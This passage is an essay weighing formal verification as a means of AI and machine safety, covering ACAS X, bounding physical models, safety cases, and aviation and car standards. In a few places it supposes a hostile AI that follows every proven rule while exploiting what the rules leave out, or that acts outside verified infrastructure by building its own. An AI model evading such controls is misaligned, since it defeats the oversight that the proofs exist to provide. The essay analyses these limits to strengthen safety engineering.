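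As predicted, AI has made proofs easy to produce, as the proofs for 123 software libraries show. Critics had mostly accepted that this might happen. They mainly doubt that people can write down the right properties to prove.

### Objections and replies

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is a moderate skeptic who likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Harsher critics don't expect any strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world, at least in the near term.

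The critics' first objection is that a proof applies to symbols rather than to physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer. The check ruled out certain design errors, but it couldn't guarantee the landing, which also depended on the parachute, the atmosphere and every transistor. The critics also argue that no adequate model exists for many of the threats that worry people most. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do, for example, would require modeling a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

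Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't need a simulation, and gives the example of a mass on a spring. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Without friction, E never changes. The term ½mv² can't be negative, so ½kx² is at most E, and x never exceeds √(2E/k). If E is 0.02 joules and k is 4 newtons per metre, the mass never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. We can establish this limit without calculating the mass's position at any particular time. The proofs about braking cars also use this method, bounding the worst case instead of predicting the exact motion.

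Such conservative models work when the worst case is tolerable, but on a busy road it isn't. If a model allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, the car in the next lane can always swerve into yours, and no controller is safe. Engineers therefore have to assume that people won't drive in certain ways, or assign probabilities to those behaviours, which requires reliable data on how people drive.

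Omohundro also points to bridges, which rarely fall down, although engineers design them from simplified equations and tables. An AI could prove that its bridge follows the same rules. But the rules were written for engineers who want the bridge to stand, and a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and exploit something they leave out. I find this the critics' best argument against using proofs to control a hostile AI, since the proof would be valid even though the bridge was designed to collapse.

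Measurement is another obstacle, because even a perfect model needs accurate starting data, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. A machine with a narrow job needs far less measurement. The crosswind car's proof, for example, requires the car's position only to within 0.25 units. But no one knows of a similarly short list of measurements that would settle whether a new virus is dangerous to a particular person.

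For biology, Omohundro suggests proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses any sequence without a digital signature from a safety committee, rather than that the sequence is harmless. Engineers can specify that rule exactly, and the proof would need no model of the human body. The committee would still have to judge which sequences are harmful. The same approach works in software. Engineers can prove that a program sends only certain kinds of message, but they can't prove that none of those messages will ever trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

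For open environments, supporters propose limiting the conditions in which the machine may operate and checking the model while the machine runs. A delivery robot might work only on mapped pavements, in daylight, below a certain speed, and stop when its readings no longer fit the model. These checks can detect some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but, as with the corridor robot's plant monitor, the fallback may not be safe once the model has failed.

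Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a quantitative guarantee, such as a bound on the probability of harm, which is more defensible than the absolute guarantee critics often attack. Such a bound is hard to establish. Aviation regulators generally expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To show this by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, an operator would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate those hours.

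Engineers therefore calculate such figures from the failure rates of the parts. If three devices each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A proof can establish that this calculation is correct, but independence is another assumption about the world, and it can be false, as with the camera and radar that both fail in heavy rain.

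Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, not just practical. One of Young's results is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. That result alone is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools can still do it for many useful controllers.

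### ACAS X as a test of maturity

It is not quite right to say that researchers verified ACAS X in 2015 or that the FAA has since deployed it. Some supporters make both claims to show that proofs about physical machines are already a mature technology.

The FAA published a technical standard for ACAS X in 2020. According to Maggard, nobody had applied for certification under that standard by September 2023. In spring 2026, The Air Current reported that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version.

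In the 2015 study by Jeannin and colleagues, 97.7 per cent of the points in the table were "safe or unresolvable" with a three-second pilot delay. This figure is not a safety rate because it includes situations in which no advisory could have prevented a near collision. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example to coordinate with another equipped aircraft, and covered only one intruder at a time.

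Nor does checking every point in the table settle what happens between them. Suppose the highest score wins, and the scores at two neighbouring points are:

| Advisory | First point | Halfway | Second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Level off | 6 | 6 | 6 |

"Level off" wins halfway, although it wins at neither point. A check of the two points would never have examined it.

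Critics can also object that real intruders don't fly in straight lines. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) answers part of this objection by modelling the encounter as a game. The pilot tries in good faith to avoid a collision, while the intruder makes independent decisions and may make matters worse, perhaps out of confusion. Researchers can evidently improve a model step by step without a perfect theory of how pilots behave.

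The public case for ACAS X rests mostly on evidence other than proofs. The Air Current reports a 20 per cent reduction in collision risk and 65 per cent fewer nuisance alerts. FlightGlobal reports a simulation in which a prototype for helicopters would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the Washington collision. The FAA warns operators that collision avoidance equipment alone does not ensure safe separation in every case, and leaves responsibility with the crew. ACAS X is good evidence that proofs can reveal faults in an industrial design early enough for engineers to fix them, but it is not an example of a regulator accepting a proof that a machine is safe.

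### Narrow machines and general AI

For a cruise control or a corridor robot, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critics value proofs about code and expect verified onboard models to make cars and drones safer. Omohundro accepts that engineers can't prevent physical failures and can only bound their probability and limit the damage. The two sides still disagree about how much confidence a given model deserves, but tests of brakes, sensors and reaction times can narrow that disagreement.

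Tests can't do the same for general AI, because the dispute is about whether anyone can write the specification. A cruise control has one output, an acceleration, and one main way to do harm. A general-purpose assistant can write an email, order a chemical or give advice, and the harm may depend on what several people do months later. A true sentence can mislead when someone repeats it out of context. Fixing the operating domain doesn't help much either, because people want such a system for its ability to do new things.

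Supporters also differ in what they hope to prove. Omohundro has said that he focuses on protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, not on proving that the AI itself behaves well. That aim is much more achievable, and close to the one ARIA adopted when it turned to verified cyber-defence. Critics reply that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own. Verified infrastructure would hinder such an AI without making it safe.

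### Recording what has been proved

Engineers bring proofs, tests and assumptions together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Part of one for the corridor robot might look like this:

| Claim | Status | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model, the robot never hits the obstacle | Proved | KeYmaera X proof | A change to the model |
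| The machine code allows only what the model allows | Proved | Isabelle and HOL4 proofs | A different processor |
| Each cycle takes at most 0.22 seconds | Tested | Timings from the trial | A slower sensor or controller |
| The sensor detects the obstacle | Tested | Detection rate of about 94 per cent | The rate is already too low |
| The obstacle doesn't approach the robot | Assumed | Rules about who may use the corridor | Someone pushing a trolley |
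| The controller can't alter the sandbox's memory | Assumed | None yet; seL4 could supply a proof | A bug in the controller |

The obvious weak point in this argument is the sensor, so the builders should spend their next month working on it rather than proving another theorem.

A paper safety case soon goes out of date if engineers retrain the network every week. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a 2026 prototype that stores each claim as a machine-readable record containing the property, a description, how it was measured, the result, the evidence and the conditions under which the result holds. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Claims can depend on other claims, and the software blocks a release if a required claim is missing or too weak.

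The records can mislead if the rules for combining them are unsound. Zhao suggests a cautious score of 0.6 for two models that vote together and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. But if the pair answers correctly only when both models do, and one fails on 20 per cent of inputs and the other on a different 40 per cent, the pair succeeds on only 40 per cent. A contract between verified components therefore needs a proof of the combined score rather than a convention for choosing it.

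### What aviation and car guidance accepts

Aviation software usually has to meet the DO-178C standard, whose requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. According to Maggard, collision avoidance software must meet Level B, the second strictest of five, if its failure could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew. The FAA tolerates a higher probability of failure than is usual at this level because pilots also look out of the window and air traffic controllers watch the radar, so a machine without a pilot may not get the same allowance.

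Under DO-178C, developers trace every piece of code to a requirement, and a supplement lets them use formal proofs in place of some tests. They can't trace a neural network's individual weights this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks for "learning assurance" in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Developers must define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, test the trained model on separate data and monitor its inputs in service. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, provided their models stop learning before they enter service. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA also distinguishes fixed models from those that keep learning, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

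Car makers work with several overlapping standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera mistaking a white lorry for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on training data, testing and safety arguments for AI. UL 4600 calls for a full safety case for autonomous vehicles but doesn't prescribe a technology or a numerical pass mark. A proof that a network meets its specification can count as evidence under any of these documents, but none of them requires one for a learned component. A developer who offered only the proof would still have to justify the data, the sensors and the operating domain.

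### Matching the proof to the machine

An inspector or a buyer also needs to know that the proof is about the machine in front of them. For the corridor robot, they could proceed as follows:

1. Read the theorem and its assumptions, then run the proof checker on the published proof.
2. Build the program from its source code and confirm that the result is identical, bit for bit, to the machine code in the theorem.
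3. Ask the robot what it has loaded. A security chip can compute the program's hash at start-up and sign it with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. Compare the constants, sensors, motors and brakes with those in the model.

The last step is the hardest to automate. The sandbox gets its maximum speed and time limit from a function that the robot's builders supply, so changing those values does not change the sandbox's hash. A hash of the settings file would reveal that change, but it would not reveal that a slower sensor had made the time limit false.

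Critics doubt that anyone could fully inspect a complicated machine, and point out that the user of an online AI service has no way to inspect the machine that runs it. Omohundro proposes chips that erase their keys when tampered with, and signed records of how each part was made and maintained. A remote user could also use signed hashes from a data centre to check which program is running there. Users would then have to trust the chip's maker and the people who sign the records, which may be easier than trusting every operator.

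Physical parts also change after the inspection. A car's brakes wear, so within months the car may no longer achieve the guaranteed braking rate in its proof, even though every signature is still valid. Someone has to measure the brakes again, and the approval should lapse if nobody does.
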